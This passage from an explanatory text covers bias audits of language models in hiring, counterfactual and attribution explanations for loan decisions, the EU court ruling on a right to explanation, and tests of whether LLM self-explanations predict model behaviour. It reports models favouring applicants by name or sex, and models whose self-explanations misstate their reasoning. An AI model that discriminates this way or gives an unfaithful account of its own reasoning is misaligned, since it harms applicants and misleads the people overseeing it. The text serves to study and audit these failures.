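Later studies have tested more models and many more applications. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models the same 24,024 pairs of applicants for real job postings. Within each pair, everything was identical except the first and last names. Only pairs in which the two applicants got different answers affect the gap. GPT-3.5-turbo, for example, accepted only the white applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black applicant in 443. The gap is (953 − 443) ÷ 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points. These are the results for six of the models, from Gao and colleagues:

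| Model and release date | Gap in favour of white names (points) | 95% confidence interval | Pairs where only the white applicant got a yes | Pairs where only the Black applicant got a yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo, May 2023 | +2.12 | +1.82 to +2.43 | 953 | 443 |
| GPT-4o-mini, July 2024 | −0.61 | −0.87 to −0.35 | 381 | 527 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, July 2024 | −3.01 | −3.50 to −2.51 | 1,460 | 2,183 |
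| DeepSeek-V3.1, August 2025 | −1.04 | −1.42 to −0.66 | 985 | 1,234 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, March 2026 | −0.14 | −0.48 to +0.21 | 871 | 904 |
| GLM-5.1, April 2026 | −1.60 | −1.91 to −1.29 | 511 | 895 |

None of the 13 models released after 2023 significantly favoured white names. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training first pushed models towards favouring minority applicants and then towards neutrality. Their explanation is plausible, but the claim that the bias reversed rests on one model from 2023, and a paired test cannot show what caused the change.

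GPT-5.4-mini has almost no overall gap between the two groups, but the last two columns show that changing the name changed its answer in 1,775 pairs, or 7.4% of them, compared with 5.8% for the older GPT-3.5-turbo. Some of these changes may be random, because models do not always give the same answer twice, even on settings meant to ensure it. Running identical applications repeatedly would show how many.

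Five newer models did better in a smaller set of cases. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to models including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. In hiring, the shortlisting rate for Black names was 0.2 points below the rate for white names (interval −0.5 to +0.2). None of the 36 planned comparisons remained significant after they corrected for the one or two that would probably look significant by chance. When a model ranked several candidates, the advantage of being listed first was at least about as large as any racial or sex difference they measured.

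This is encouraging, but Vohra and Ravikiran used short prompts and only 12 basic profiles for each type of decision. Karvonen and Marks found little bias in older models when the prompts were short. Vohra and Ravikiran's result does not show how the newer models would behave if the prompt included a company description and an instruction to accept only the best candidates.

The result can also depend on which decision a tester measures. Gao and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini favoured women for callbacks by 1.85 points. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked the same model and four others to estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, each in male and female versions. All five models gave the male versions higher estimates, by 1% to 2.8%, and GPT-4o-mini's were $899 higher on average. An employer who used GPT-4o-mini for both tasks might therefore favour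 women when choosing whom to interview and men when setting pay.

The two results are not fully comparable, because Keita and colleagues changed more than the name. The male versions used words such as "technical", and the female versions used words such as "understanding". When both versions had the same descriptions, the male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in some models, but not all.

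### What carries over from one test to the next

Testers have much more control over a model than over an employer. Kline and colleagues waited a day or two between pairs of applications so that companies would not notice the experiment, and no employer assessed the same application under two names. Rerunning a model with only the name changed can identify which decisions depend on the name, which the employer experiments could not. But the employers were making decisions about real vacancies, while the model studies used prompts that researchers had written, so it is harder to tell how closely the model tests resemble the way companies use these models.

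Results for models can also go out of date quickly. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) tested how four language models chose startups to invest in, and tried to repeat the test a year later. By then, two of the models had been retired and a third was no longer available through the same service. The fourth had the same name but showed a significantly different pattern of bias. For example, its preference for founders from elite universities had shrunk by about a fifth. The replacement models also had that preference, to different degrees, so the old result was still a reasonable guide to the direction of the bias but not its size. In New York City, employers can rely on a bias audit of a hiring tool for up to a year. In Kline and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the differences between companies stayed similar from one round of applications to the next.

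A paired test can establish that a factor affects decisions on average, for the applications, prompts and version tested, but not why it does. Karvonen and Marks removed the names from résumés and added membership of a college's alumni network to each. Some models favoured candidates from Howard University and Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those from Georgetown and Emory. The models might have been inferring race or responding to something else about the colleges. Applying the edit for race, which came from different texts, greatly reduced the preference. This suggests that the models were treating the college as a sign of race, a conclusion that would have been hard to establish by changing the résumés alone.

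Regulators could use outside tests to decide when to ask for more information. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) proposes that strong disparities between groups should create a presumption that a company must disclose more about its system, which the company could try to rebut. This takes less work than examining every system in detail, and companies can report outcomes by group without exposing trade secrets. But a system like GPT-5.4-mini might never trigger the requirement, because its average gap is close to zero even though a different name can change an individual applicant's result.

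## A refused loan explained by changed inputs

People refused a loan usually care more about their own case than about group averages. They may want to know why the lender refused, whether they have grounds to object, and what they could change to get a different answer. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell argue in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) that telling applicants which different inputs would have changed the decision can help with all three. In their example, an applicant learns that the lender refused a loan because their income was £30,000, and that it would have offered one at £45,000.

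Wachter and colleagues call this a counterfactual explanation. It describes how the decision depends on facts about the applicant, but not how the model combines those facts. They doubt that anyone could explain the inner logic of a network with millions of weights to a layperson, or that most applicants would find it useful.

### The nearest successful application

Suppose a lender scores applications with the following rule, in which income and debt are in units of €10,000:

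score = 2 × income − 3 × debt

The lender approves scores of 4 or more. An applicant with an income of €40,000 and debts of €20,000 scores 2 × 4 − 3 × 2 = 2, so the lender refuses the loan. The lender would have approved it if the income had been €50,000, because the score would have been 10 − 6 = 4, or if the debts had been about €13,300, because 8 − 3 × 1.33 is about 4.

Anyone can find these answers with a rule this simple. For a neural network, software has to search for them. The method of Wachter and colleagues looks for the changed application *x*′ that minimises

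λ( *f*(*x*′) − *y*′ )² + *d*(*x*, *x*′).

- *x* is the actual application, which here has an income of 4 and a debt of 2.
- *f*(*x*′) is the model's score for the changed application, and *y*′ is the score the applicant needs, which is 4. Squaring the difference penalises applications that miss the target.
- *d*(*x*, *x*′) is the distance between the two applications, which keeps the changes small.
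- λ sets how much missing the target counts compared with the distance.

If λ is too low, the software stops short of the target. Suppose a €10,000 change in income counts as a distance of 1, and changing income raises the score more per unit of distance than changing anything else. With λ = 1, the best answer is an income of €48,750, which gives a score of only 3.75. With λ = 100, it is €49,987.50, which gives 3.9975. The software therefore raises λ in steps until the score is close enough to the target.

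The distance needs a way to compare changes in different inputs, such as income and years in a job. Wachter and colleagues suggest

*d*(*x*, *x*′) = the sum, over all inputs *k*, of |*x*ₖ − *x*′ₖ| / MADₖ.

The median absolute deviation (MAD) measures how much an input varies between people. To calculate it for income, the software finds the median income, works out how far each person's income is from it, and takes the median of those gaps. A change to an input then counts for less if people differ widely on that input.

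This choice can decide which explanation the applicant gets. If the MAD is €10,000 for income and €5,000 for debt, raising income by €10,000 is a distance of 1 and cutting debt by €6,667 is a distance of 1.33, so the software would report the higher income. If the MAD for debt were also €10,000, the debt cut would be a distance of only 0.67, and the software would report that instead. The explanation changes because the other people in the data are different, even though the applicant and the lender's rule are the same.

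A different formula for distance would give another answer. If the software added up the squares of the changes, without adjusting for how much people vary, it would suggest earning about €3,100 more and owing about €4,600 less. Wachter and colleagues prefer their own formula partly because it tends to change only a few inputs, which makes the explanation easier to understand.

They tried several distances on a small network with 941 weights that predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam score and race. For each of five students, they searched for the changes that would produce an average prediction. With unadjusted squared distances, and with race restricted to the two values in the data, the search proposed an earlier grade average of −1.6 for one student. With the MAD distance, it did not change the earlier grades. It changed only the exam score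 for three students, but for the other two, who were Black, it also changed their race to white. One of these two students would have had an average prediction with an exam score of 33.5 and if, in the words of the explanation, "you were 'white'".

The method showed that race affected the network's output, without anyone examining its 941 weights. But Wachter and colleagues warn that an explanation that leaves out race does not show that race had no effect. For white students, for example, explanations of the same network's output changed only their exam scores.

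An applicant can use a counterfactual explanation without access to the model, but the software that produces it may need access. Wachter and colleagues used an optimiser of the kind that trains neural networks, which normally requires access to the weights. Other methods need only black-box access. They try many altered applications and keep the approved one closest to the original.

### Several correct answers

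Either a higher income or a lower debt would have been enough to get the loan approved, so neither change was necessary. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) distinguishes necessary from sufficient reasons and finds that nearly all existing methods produce sufficient reasons for a single case. An applicant who hears only about income may wrongly conclude that nothing else would have helped.

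Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several different explanations, but the lender still has to choose which ones. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) point out in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* that this choice gives the lender a good deal of power, which it may use in its own interest.

Suppose the lender also deducts 2 points from anyone who lives in certain postcodes. An applicant in one of them has an income of €50,000 and debts of €20,000, and scores 10 − 6 − 2 = 2. Either an income of €60,000 or a postcode without the deduction would have led to approval. If the lender mentions only the income, the explanation is accurate, but the applicant doesn't learn that the postcode mattered. Norvig's applicant, whose lender blamed too little collateral, was in the same position. A counterfactual explanation rules out an invented reason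 if someone can check it, but the lender can still choose which true reason to give.

One solution is to let applicants choose which inputs to change. Wachter and colleagues mention an earlier proposal by Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale that would let consumers enter hypothetical changes to their credit histories and see the effect. An applicant who suspected that their postcode had counted against them could then enter a different one and see whether the decision changed. Wachter and colleagues also suggest giving independent auditors a way to request explanations directly from the lender's system.

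However, the more questions a lender answers, the more of its model it reveals. Barocas and colleagues expect lenders to resist for this reason. In the original example, two answers are enough to reveal the whole approval rule. An applicant who knows that an income of 5 with a debt of 2 and an income of 4 with a debt of 1.33 both just pass can draw a straight line through the two points. That line separates all the applications that succeed from those that fail. This works only if the applicant knows the boundary is straight. A complex model would take far more questions, although someone who could send unlimited applications could copy much of its behaviour.

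### From an explanation to advice

Some changes are impossible or take too long. Nobody can become younger to get a loan, and software can exclude such changes if someone specifies which inputs people cannot alter. Time is harder to account for. Barocas and colleagues imagine an applicant who needs either $5,000 more income or six more months in the same job. If a pay rise would take six months of gruelling work, the applicant may as well wait. If the applicant needs the money now and has been offered a better-paid job, the income explanation looks more useful.

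The explanation may still mislead, because it assumes that one entry on the form changes while everything else stays the same, and people can rarely change their lives in that way. Moving to a better-paid job raises income but resets the length of employment, so a model that uses both could refuse the loan again. Waiting for a pay rise in the old job increases both, so a smaller rise than the one given in the explanation might be enough.

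The same problem can make an explanation overstate the change an applicant needs. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, describe a lender that adds an applicant's salary to five times their bank balance and approves totals of $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 has a total of $200,000. If only one figure changed, the applicant would need a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000. But if people in this applicant's position save 30% of their salary, a salary rise of $10,000 is enough, rather than $25,000. The rise also adds $3,000 to the balance, which counts five times, so the total goes up by $10,000 + $15,000 and reaches $225,000.

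In the euro example, a side effect could instead lower the score. If the applicant takes a job that pays €50,000 but borrows €5,000 for a car to get there, the new score is 2 × 5 − 3 × 2.5 = 2.5, and the applicant gets another refusal despite doing what the explanation suggested.

Karimi and colleagues prove that acting on a counterfactual explanation is generally guaranteed to work only if the inputs a person changes do not affect any other inputs. They propose searching instead for the set of actions that takes the least effort, using a causal model to predict everything each action would change. In the car example, the causal model would need to include that this job requires a car and that this applicant would have to borrow to buy one. Even complete knowledge of the lender's model, including all its weights, would not provide this information, because it concerns the applicant's life.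 The gap between explanation and advice is therefore not specific to behavioural testing.

Wachter and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They argued that accurate causal models are very hard to build, and that explanations can be useful without them. Their best example is a mistake in the data. If the lender recorded debts of €20,000 when the applicant owed only €10,000, correcting the entry raises the score to 8 − 3 = 5. The correction changes no other input, so changing one input at a time is the right test here. Counterfactual explanations are therefore better suited to challenging a decision than to planning a new application.

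An applicant who follows good advice may still be refused. The lender may replace its model before the applicant reapplies, or a complex model might approve an income of €50,000 but refuse €55,000. Wachter and colleagues suggest that lenders could agree by contract to approve anyone who meets the stated terms within a set period. The explanation would then be a promise, somewhat like the commitments that Peters thinks people make when they give reasons.

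### Scores for each input

Another common approach gives each input a number meant to show how much it mattered. One of the best-known methods is LIME, from *Why Should I Trust You?* by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016). It makes many slightly altered copies of the full set of inputs, runs the model on each copy and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. Inputs with large weights count as important for the decision.

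For the example lender, LIME would find weights of about 2 for income and −3 for debt, which match the lender's actual rule. It needs access to the scores to do this. If LIME received only "approved" or "refused", and altered the application by only a few hundred euros, the lender would refuse every copy. LIME would then give both inputs a weight of zero, even though both affect the decision.

It is difficult to choose how far to alter the inputs. Wachter and colleagues compare the problem to telling a driver how to go north. Pointing north is good enough for a short trip, but on a longer one the road may double back, and for a very long one the driver should probably head for the motorway, whatever direction it lies in. They show that, for a curved function with one input, a narrow range and a wide range can give opposite answers about whether increasing the input raises the score. LIME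 also relies on a sample of altered inputs, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) cautions that LIME's explanations contain uncertainty that users should not overlook.

A different approach uses Shapley values, which were designed in cooperative game theory to divide a payment among players who earned it together. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied them to models in a method called SHAP. *Generating Counterfactual and Contrastive Explanations using SHAP* (2019) describes the inputs as the players and the payment as the difference between the prediction being explained and the average prediction.

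To calculate the values, the software starts from the average prediction and reveals the person's details one at a time. It credits each detail with the change in the prediction when that detail is revealed. Because the order can matter, the software averages each detail's change over all possible orders.

Suppose a lender's model gives 1 to people with both a high income and a low debt, and 0 to everyone else. Half of all applicants have a high income, half have a low debt, and the two are unrelated, so the average output is 0.25. For an applicant who has both, revealing the high income first raises the expected output from 0.25 to 0.5, and revealing the low debt then raises it to 1. Income gets 0.25 and debt gets 0.5 in this order, and the shares are reversed if debt is revealed first. Averaging over the two orders gives each input 0.375, which adds up to the full difference of 0.75 between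 the applicant's output and the average.

For the original lender, the order makes no difference. If the average applicant has an income of €50,000 and debts of €10,000, the average score is 10 − 3 = 7. The refused applicant scores 2, which is 5 points lower. Income contributes 2 × (4 − 5) = −2 to the difference, and debt contributes −3 × (2 − 1) = −3.

Since 1985, American lenders have had official guidance that works in much the same way. Barocas and colleagues explain that a lender that refuses credit must tell the applicant the main reasons, in practice no more than four. One way to find them is to compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for all applicants. The example lender would name debt, since the applicant lost 3 points on debt and only 2 on income. The nearest successful application might involve income instead, as it did when debts varied less than incomes.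 Both answers are accurate, because the factor that counted most against the applicant need not be the one that required the smallest change. The American notices can also be very vague, as when a lender writes "length of residence" without saying whether it was too long or too short.

Shapley values can be misleading even for this simple rule. Every extra €10,000 of income adds 2 points to the score, but income has a value of −2 here because this applicant earns less than average. Someone might take the negative value to mean that more income lowers the score. For an applicant with an average income, the value would be zero, although extra income would help just as much.

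### When different models get the same score

An applicant who knows the average income and knows that the rule is a weighted sum can work out the effect of a rise from the Shapley value. This stops being possible when the model may have any shape. Consider a model with one input, which is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability. These are three possible versions:

| Model | Output at −1 | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Average output | Shapley value at input 0 |
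|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Falling | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Flat | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Because there is only one input, its Shapley value is the whole difference between the output and the average. At input 0, the output and the average are both 1 in every version, so the Shapley value is zero. A person with an input of 0 who wants a higher output should increase the input in the first version and decrease it in the second, and can do nothing in the third. The Shapley value does not help them choose, because it is the same in every version.

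In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that the problem affects every scoring method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if the scores for all inputs add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction over some comparison data. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate effects of its inputs, each input gets the score it would get by itself. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, another widely used method, have both properties.

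The theorem concerns someone who wants to know how the output responds when one input changes within a chosen range. Suppose they want to tell a rising response from a falling one, using only the scores. Let *p* be the lowest probability, across all the models that rise, that their test correctly answers "rising". Let *q* be the lowest probability, across all the models that fall, that it correctly answers "falling". The theorem states that

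*p* + *q* ≤ 1.

Tossing a coin gives *p* = *q* = 0.5, and always answering "rising" gives *p* = 1 and *q* = 0. Both methods reach the limit without using any information about the model. The limit also applies to any other pair of responses, such as changing and staying flat.

The proof needs two assumptions. First, the chosen range must lie inside the possible values of the input, and the comparison data must include some values outside the range. A single training example outside it is enough. Second, the family of possible models must include models that behave in either of the two ways within the range and are made up of straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size generally do.

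Adding two more inputs to the example shows why these assumptions matter. Let the input be −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2, with equal probability, and suppose the person cares only about the range from −1 to 1. The outputs in that range are 0, 1 and 2 in a rising model and 2, 1 and 0 in a falling one. If the outputs at −2 and 2 are 3 and 4, the average is 2 in both models, and the Shapley value at 0 is −1. If they are −1 and −2 instead, the average is 0 in both models, and the Shapley value is +1. Because the Shapley value compares the output at 0 with the average over all inputs, changing the outputs at −2 and 2 can give either model any score, even though those outputs are irrelevant to the person's question.

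The theorem is about the worst case, and it means that a user who knows only that the model is a flexible network has no guarantee of doing better than chance. Scores can still be useful for some models, and Bilodeau and colleagues note that most methods give the right answer when the model is linear. They also found that errors are common on average, even in a family of very simple curves that does not meet the theorem's assumptions. For the point and data they considered, the score had the opposite sign to the slope in 25% to 50% of cases.

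Real networks might be easier to explain than the ones in a proof, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, including one on credit approval. They tested how well explanation methods predicted whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input at all. They found the true answers by running each network on altered inputs. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Methods that use only the area near the example, such as LIME, sometimes did much better on tables of data, but no method clearly beat chance on images.

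Shapley values correctly divide up the difference from an average. They were never meant to answer "what if" questions, but people use them that way. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a cancer-trial study that interpreted Shapley values near zero as meaning that an eligibility rule had no effect on the trial's result. A refused applicant is likely to make the same mistake, because they want to know what would have changed the answer.

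*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) contains a computer-checked proof that no ranking of inputs by importance can be faithful, stable and complete when the inputs move together. If income and savings usually rise together, a lender could train two equally accurate models, one relying more on income and the other more on savings. A ranking that matches each model has to change if retraining replaces one with the other. To stay the same, it must either be wrong about one of the models or leave the order of income and savings open.

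### Asking the model directly

As a remedy, Bilodeau and colleagues propose defining the question exactly and then running the model on the inputs that answer it. To find out whether €5,000 more income would have been enough, the lender can enter €45,000. The score is 9 − 6 = 3, so it would not have been enough. This test takes one run and does not depend on other applicants or on a choice of distance.

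Broader questions need more runs. Suppose the question is whether any change of up to 5% in an input could move the output by more than 1%. Nobody can try every value in that range, but random trials are enough if the output cannot jump suddenly. Bilodeau and colleagues assume that the output never changes by more than *L* times the change in the input. If the input can change by up to δ and the smallest change in output that matters is ε, then *n* random trials detect it with a probability of at least

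1 − (1 − 2ε / (*L*δ))ⁿ,

and never raise a false alarm. With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and *L* = 1, each trial has a 40% chance of detecting the effect. Five trials detect it 92% of the time.

The number of trials needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs that change at once, and a test of ten inputs together needs roughly 20,000. More trials are also needed when the output can change more abruptly. If *L* were 100 instead of 1, a single input would need about 575 trials for a 90% chance of detection. In Norvig's description of image classifiers, a tiny step off a narrow path leads somewhere unknown, which means that *L* may be very large. A lender can thoroughly test a loan form with a few dozen entries around one applicant, but a photograph has far too many pixels for this.

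LIME and SHAP both run the model on changed inputs, then reduce the results to one number per input. This loses the answer to the applicant's question, which the runs themselves could have provided. The theorem is therefore evidence against this kind of summary, though it is sometimes taken as evidence against explaining models by their behaviour in general. Bilodeau and colleagues' remedy also relies on the model's behaviour, and it needs only black-box access.

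### What the EU's highest court decided

Wachter and colleagues argued in their paper that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, contained no legally binding right to an explanation of an automated decision. They proposed counterfactual explanations that companies could provide anyway. But in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU has since recognised "a genuine right to an explanation" and mentioned changed inputs as one way to provide it.

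The case began when a mobile phone company refused a customer in Austria, whom the judgment calls CK, a contract for €10 a month. An automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. When she asked how Dun & Bradstreet had reached that result, it told her that it had given certain social and demographic data about her equal weight. But the information it sent her, including a score, suggested that her credit standing was very good.

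An Austrian court found in 2019 that this was not an adequate explanation, but the city authorities in Vienna refused to enforce the ruling, so CK went to court again. An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought CK should get the data used about her, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor and the ranges within which different data got the same value. The expert also wanted the company to list the scores calculated by the same rule over a year, so that CK could check whether the information was accurate. The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice what the GDPR requires.

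The judgment of 27 February 2025 concerns people's right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. The Court held that a company must explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied" to a person's data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, and it must let the person tell which of their data the company used. The company must provide it even if its system is complicated.

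Handing over the algorithm does not meet this standard. The Court considers neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step concise and intelligible enough. The GDPR therefore does not require complete transparency, and a company that published all its model's weights could still break the law, because people can have access to a model without understanding its decisions. A formula as short as the example lender's might well be acceptable, since the Court objects to complexity.

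In paragraph 62 of the judgment, the Court of Justice of the EU writes that, for profiling of this kind, the Vienna court "could, inter alia, find" it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell the person how far a variation in their data would have led to a different result. The Court's press release is similarly cautious, saying that such information "could in particular be appropriate". The formal ruling at the end of the judgment does not mention it. National courts may therefore accept this kind of explanation but do not have to, and companies cannot assume that it will always be enough.

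A single nearest counterfactual could easily fall short of what the judgment requires. If Dun & Bradstreet told CK only that a different address would have changed the result, she would not learn whether it had also used her age or sex. The Court refers to variation in "the personal data taken into account", which suggests that an explanation should cover more than the smallest change that would have altered the result. A statement about each input would fit the judgment better and make it harder for a company to leave out an embarrassing input.

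The words "actually applied" matter because the information CK received did not match the decision. The Court ruled that Dun & Bradstreet must explain how it reached the real result and why that result differed from the one it had sent her. Wachter and colleagues' proposal would have had the same weakness if nobody could check the company's statements. Someone outside the company must be able to run the model that made the decision, so Wachter and colleagues recommend that companies either calculate explanations when they make the decision or keep a copy of the model.

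The company had argued that its method was a trade secret. The Court ruled that a company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets, or other people's data, must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally denied people access when it would compromise a trade secret. The Court found this incompatible with the GDPR because a country cannot decide the outcome of every case in advance.

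Under this arrangement, a person could get a short behavioural explanation, and an authority with access to the model could check it by running the changed inputs. The Court does not require this check, but its ruling removes the main legal obstacle to it.

### Rights under the AI Act and the future of the GDPR

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates a separate right to an explanation. A person significantly affected by a decision can ask for a clear account of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, an unofficial guide, notes that the GDPR's rules cover only fully automated decisions, while Article 86 applies even if a human made the final decision based on the system's output. The organisation using the system, such as a lender, must provide the explanation, rather than the system's developer. The right covers most systems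 on the Act's list of high-risk uses. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) confirms that systems for judging people's creditworthiness count as high-risk.

Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force six days earlier (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, the amendment delays Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III until 2 December 2027 for systems on the high-risk list, and leaves the dates of provisions it does not address unchanged. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so the right appears to have applied since August.

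Its practical effect is less certain. The delayed sections include the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so a lender could argue that it has no high-risk system to explain until those rules apply. The developer's duty to supply instructions is also delayed, and Agent Liability EU identifies those instructions as the lender's source of information for an explanation. A refused applicant who wants an explanation before December 2027 probably has a stronger claim under the GDPR, if the decision was fully automated.

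The GDPR may also change, because the European Commission has proposed amendments in a separate package. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that they would weaken Article 22, which now prohibits fully automated decisions with serious effects except in limited cases. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* later reported that a draft by the member states had dropped this change. Liberties, another campaign group, warns that a proposed amendment to Article 12 would make it harder for people to access their data. CK won her case by using the right of access, so limits on that right could matter as much to applicants as a change to Article 22. Member states were still negotiating the amendments in April 2026, according to a note from the Council of the EU.

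## Explanations scored by whether they predict behaviour

A language model will write out its reasons when a user asks for them. These self-explanations can be fluent and sensible but wrong, as was Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of how it had added two numbers. Few users can trace a model's computation to check an explanation, but they can test whether it predicts the model's behaviour. If a model advises a lender to refuse a loan because of the applicant's debts, the lender can predict its advice for the same applicant with smaller debts, then run that application and compare the result.

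Counterfactual simulatability measures how well an explanation lets a person or another model predict a system's outputs on changed inputs.

### Generality and precision

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, measured this with two scores. A model receives an input *x* and produces an output *o*ₓ and an explanation *e*ₓ. An observer reads all three and infers what the model would output for a changed input *x*′, an inference written as *h*(*x*′). Sometimes the explanation has no bearing on the changed input, so the observer can't infer anything. The scores use only the remaining changed inputs, the set *C*\*.

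- Precision is the share of inputs in *C*\* for which the observer is right, meaning that *h*(*x*′) = *o*ₓ′.
- Generality is 1 minus the average similarity between pairs of inputs in *C*\*.

Suppose a model answers "yes" to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. An observer who relies on this explanation would expect "yes" to two changed versions of the question, "Can sparrows fly?" and "Can penguins fly?" If the model answers "yes" for sparrows and "no" for penguins, the explanation's precision is 1/2. The model is right about penguins, but its explanation misled the observer about how it would answer.

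One measure of similarity divides the number of words two questions share by the number of different words they contain between them, ignoring common words such as "can". These two questions share "fly" and contain three different words, so their similarity is 1/3 and the generality, which is one minus the similarity, is 2/3. "Can pigs use chopsticks?" would not count, because the explanation implies nothing about it. An explanation that mentioned only eagles might be perfectly precise, but it would apply to few other questions.

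### Convincing explanations were no more precise

Chen and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which newer models have since replaced, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. In one task, the models answered yes-or-no questions that require several facts. Human observers correctly inferred the model's answer to about 77% of the changed questions with GPT-3.5's explanations and 81% to 84% with GPT-4's. In the other task, the models chose which of two replies to a post people would prefer. With GPT-4 as the observer, precision on this task was 85% to 86% for GPT-3.5 and 92% to 93% for GPT-4. It made little difference whether a model wrote its explanation before or after its answer.

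In one failure, GPT-4 answered that a BLT, a bacon sandwich, is hard to get in Casablanca because people in Morocco do not commonly eat pork. A reader would then expect it to answer that pork belly is hard to find there too, but GPT-4 answered that pork belly is not hard to find.

Chen and colleagues also asked people to rate how plausible each explanation was, based on its facts and logic. These ratings barely correlated with precision (0.012). Different raters' scores correlated with one another at 0.388, so unreliable ratings do not explain the result. Training a model to write explanations that people like may therefore make them more convincing without making them better predictors of the model's behaviour.

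### The baseline problem

To measure what an explanation contributes, researchers need a baseline, the observer's accuracy without it. Someone who knows only that a model answered "yes" about eagles will probably guess "yes" for sparrows. A precision of 80% is less impressive if the observer would have been right 78% of the time without the explanation.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured the gain as a share of the improvement still possible:

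(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

Observers correctly predicted the behaviour of Qwen3-32B, an open model, 71.2% of the time without its explanations and 81.4% of the time with them. They gained 10.3 points (the figures are rounded) out of a possible 28.8, for a score of about 36%. A score of zero means the explanations did not help, and a negative score means they misled the observers.

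The study covered 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The models answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee is likely to leave. The 7,000 pairs of questions came from existing datasets, and the two questions in a pair usually differed in only one or two details, such as a patient's age. Five models, four of them among the 18, acted as observers. Every model's explanations helped the observers on average, with scores from 11% to 37%.

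Part of the gain came from explanations making observers less likely to predict changes that didn't happen. Observers predicted a different answer in 17% to 39% of the cases where the answer had stayed the same when they had no explanation, compared with 12% to 20% when they had one.

The gain also depends on the observer, so a score describes the explanation and the observer together. Qwen3-32B, the weakest observer, improved by 11.9 percentage points, from 65.0% to 76.9%, while Gemini 3 Flash, the strongest, improved by 4.8, from 79.4% to 84.2%. The difference is smaller but remains when each gain is divided by the maximum possible gain, which gives 34% for Qwen3-32B and 23% for Gemini 3 Flash.

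A good average can hide serious failures. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. Even with the explanation, all five observers predicted the model's behaviour wrongly in 6% to 9% of cases for the commercial models in the study's breakdown, and in 15% for the smallest open model.

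### What people gained from explanations

People may use explanations differently from models. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, published in January, tested both on the same kind of yes-or-no question that Chen and colleagues had used. Some of the changed questions came from language models. Others made what linguists call pragmatic changes, which alter what a question assumes or implies:

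- replacing a word with a related one, so that a cheetah races a sports car instead of a car;
- making a claim stronger or weaker, as in "Do all birds fly?" and "Do some birds fly?";
- adding background, such as the fact that a possible pet is a large wild tiger;
- reversing an assumption, as in asking about a French president instead of a king of France.

Twenty-eight student volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers. With its explanations, their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, and their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. With about 700 predictions in each condition, the formula used for the résumé tests gives a standard error of 2.6 points, so the gain in accuracy could easily be chance, though the formula is only a rough guide here because the predictions were not independent. Confidence rose far more than the gain in accuracy could justify. One volunteer predicted correctly,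 then read an explanation comparing mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, concluded that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous, and changed to the wrong answer.

Explanations seemed to help models much more than they helped the volunteers, raising accuracy by about 31 percentage points for the weaker judge, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and 15 for the stronger one, GPT-4.1. But the models could decline to guess, which counted as a wrong answer, while the volunteers always had to choose. In one comparison, GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy rose from 47.6% to 80.7%, mainly because it guessed in 91% of cases instead of 57%. When it did guess, it was right 84.3% of the time without the explanation and 88.2% with it. The volunteers' small improvement probably better indicates how much such explanations help a person who has to make a prediction.

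### Feature scores put into words

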